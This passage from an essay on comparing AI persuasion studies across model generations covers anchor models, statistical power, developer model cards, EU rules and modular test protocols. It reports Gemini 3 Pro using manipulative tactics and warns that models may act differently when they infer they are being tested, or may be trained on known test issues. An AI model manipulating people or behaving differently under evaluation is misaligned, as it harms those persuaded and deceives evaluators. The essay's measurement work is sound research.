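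To guard against silent updates, *AI Behavioral Science* suggests regularly rerunning fixed tests, developing behavioural "fingerprints" that reveal when a system has changed, and repeating results on open-weight models, whose files anyone can keep. An open-weight model is the safest anchor, as long as researchers also archive its settings and the software that runs it. Researchers can also use two anchors and check that the gap between them stays the same. With 1,000 people per group, this check would detect a 3.5-point change in one anchor about 79% of the time, but it would miss a slow shift that affected both.

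Chen and colleagues' comparison of seven models happened to include Grok 4 in both the August and November 2025 rounds, so Grok 4 can serve as an anchor for linking them. Its effect on the minimum wage question fell by 2.0 points between rounds, so correcting for that drop adds 2.0 points to every other developer's change.

| Models | Change in effect (points) | Change linked through Grok 4 (points) |
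|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Each linked change has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so none is clearly different from zero. The three errors are also related, because if Grok 4 did badly in November by chance, all three gains are too large. The task also changed between rounds, so it is doubtful that the anchor's relative standing was stable.

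### Can GPT-4o link the British experiments?

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, have come closest to using a common protocol. Their experiments on expert persuaders, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, reused much of the design of *Levers*, and both projects included GPT-4o.

| | *Levers* | Expert persuaders (attitudes) |
|---|---|---|
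| recruitment | Prolific | Prolific |
| rating scale | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| turns | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| issues | 10, later 707 | 10, chosen by debaters |
| prompt | one of eight strategies | information strategy |
| baseline | no persuasive conversation | neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o |
| GPT-4o version | August 2024 and March 2025 | "ChatGPT-4o" |
| follow-up | one month | 5 to 10 months |

Readers can't measure progress by comparing the two projects' headline effects, because the prompts, issues and baselines differ and the later average includes ChatGPT-4o itself.

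Using GPT-4o as an anchor would solve some of these problems. Each model would be compared with GPT-4o from its own round, so the baseline would cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues could also handle differences in the prompt by using only the *Levers* conversations with the information strategy, since they assigned strategies at random. The issues are harder to match, because one model's lead over another can differ from issue to issue.

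The model's version is the most serious obstacle. "ChatGPT-4o" isn't the name of a dated release, and the two dated versions in *Levers* were 3.5 points apart. Matching to the wrong one would cause an error about twice as large as the 1.6-point gain. GPT-4o can therefore link the projects only if the researchers' records show that both used the same version, and even then only roughly. Llama-3.1-405B would be a better anchor for future rounds because it was already in *Levers* and its weights are public, though researchers would need the same fine-tuned copy.

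### What developers and regulators test

Google DeepMind has done more than the other developers to make its method reusable. Akbulut and colleagues published the protocol and materials for its manipulation studies, including the arguments on the cards that the comparison group read. The software is also available, so another laboratory could test a different company's model against the same baseline.

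Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares two successive models in a study of 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two didn't differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. The study was too small to show that they were equally persuasive. If the 421 people were split evenly between the models and about half of them changed their beliefs, the margin of error for the difference was about ±10 percentage points, and a true difference would have had to be around 14 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

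Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 against a baseline without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. A maximum is a poor way to track change because every other outcome could rise without affecting it, and because the largest estimate tends to be one inflated by chance. If four outcomes each had a true odds ratio of 2.0, and their logarithms had independent standard errors of 0.3, the largest estimate would typically be about 2.7. The maximum also depends on the study. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's largest odds ratio was 2.10 for policy and 4.76 for finance.

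Google DeepMind reported no new manipulation test for a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) infers that the model is unlikely to reach the company's risk thresholds because it has no meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That inference is weak for persuasion, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o showed.

xAI tests manipulation without human participants. In the game described in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), one model tries to get another to say a secret word within 15 turns without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games and Grok 4 won 13%, and xAI concludes that the new model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But Grok 4.20 was also one of the six AI systems in the experiments on expert persuaders, which together moved people further than champion debaters did. Winning a word game against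 a small model evidently says little about changing a voter's mind.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published less that could be used to track persuasion across model generations. Akbulut and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 comparison of Claude generations and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave but contains no measurements. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework.

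The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. It doesn't prescribe a shared experiment, so two companies could both comply and still produce results that aren't comparable. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on participants. Experiments can therefore measure only milder effects, and regulators have to judge what those effects imply.

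### One situation, measured ever more precisely

A fixed protocol could make studies agree with each other and still be misleading. If Landy and colleagues had used one team's materials everywhere, the results would probably have been consistent, but for some hypotheses another team's materials would have reversed them. Similarly, a protocol built around British policy and one prompt might show a steady gain across model generations that doesn't exist for health advice or fundraising.

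The size of this problem depends on how much the gain itself varies. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of the new model's gain across situations, and suppose that researchers divide $n$ people per group among $m$ randomly chosen situations. As an estimate of the average gain across all situations, the result has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\omega^2}{m}}$$

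In the earlier experiment with 24 models, the benefit of model size varied between issues with a standard deviation of about 70% of its average. If the same ratio held for an average gain of 1.6 points, the standard deviation between issues, $\omega$, would be about 1.1 points. A protocol that tested a single issue with 2,500 people per group would then have a standard error of 1.24 points. Recruiting ten times as many people would reduce it only to 1.11, whereas spreading the original 2,500 per group over ten issues would reduce it to 0.66. Differences in prompts, countries and outcomes add further variation.

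Researchers can combine a fixed core with a set of modules. The core stays the same in every round to track change over time. Each module changes one feature, such as the country, the prompt or the outcome, and participants are randomly assigned to the core or a module. Comparing two models with 2,500 people per group in the core and 250 per group in each of ten modules would require 10,000 people. A single module would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so it could reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more. Together, the ten modules could still show whether the average gain carries over to other situations.

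Megastudies, which are large social-science experiments, already work on a similar principle. Many teams design treatments, and one organiser tests them all on the same population with the same outcome. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared 54 programmes for encouraging exercise among 61,293 gym members. Persuasion researchers could invite outside teams to write the modules, which would also let them measure how much the results depend on who designed the materials.

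A publicly known core set of issues could become less useful over time. Developers might train their models on those issues, deliberately or by accident, and *AI Behavioral Science* warns that a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. Researchers could check for these problems by replacing a fifth of the issues in each round and keeping the new ones secret until testing ends. If a model did much better on the old issues than on the new ones, and the anchor didn't, familiarity with the test would be a likely explanation.
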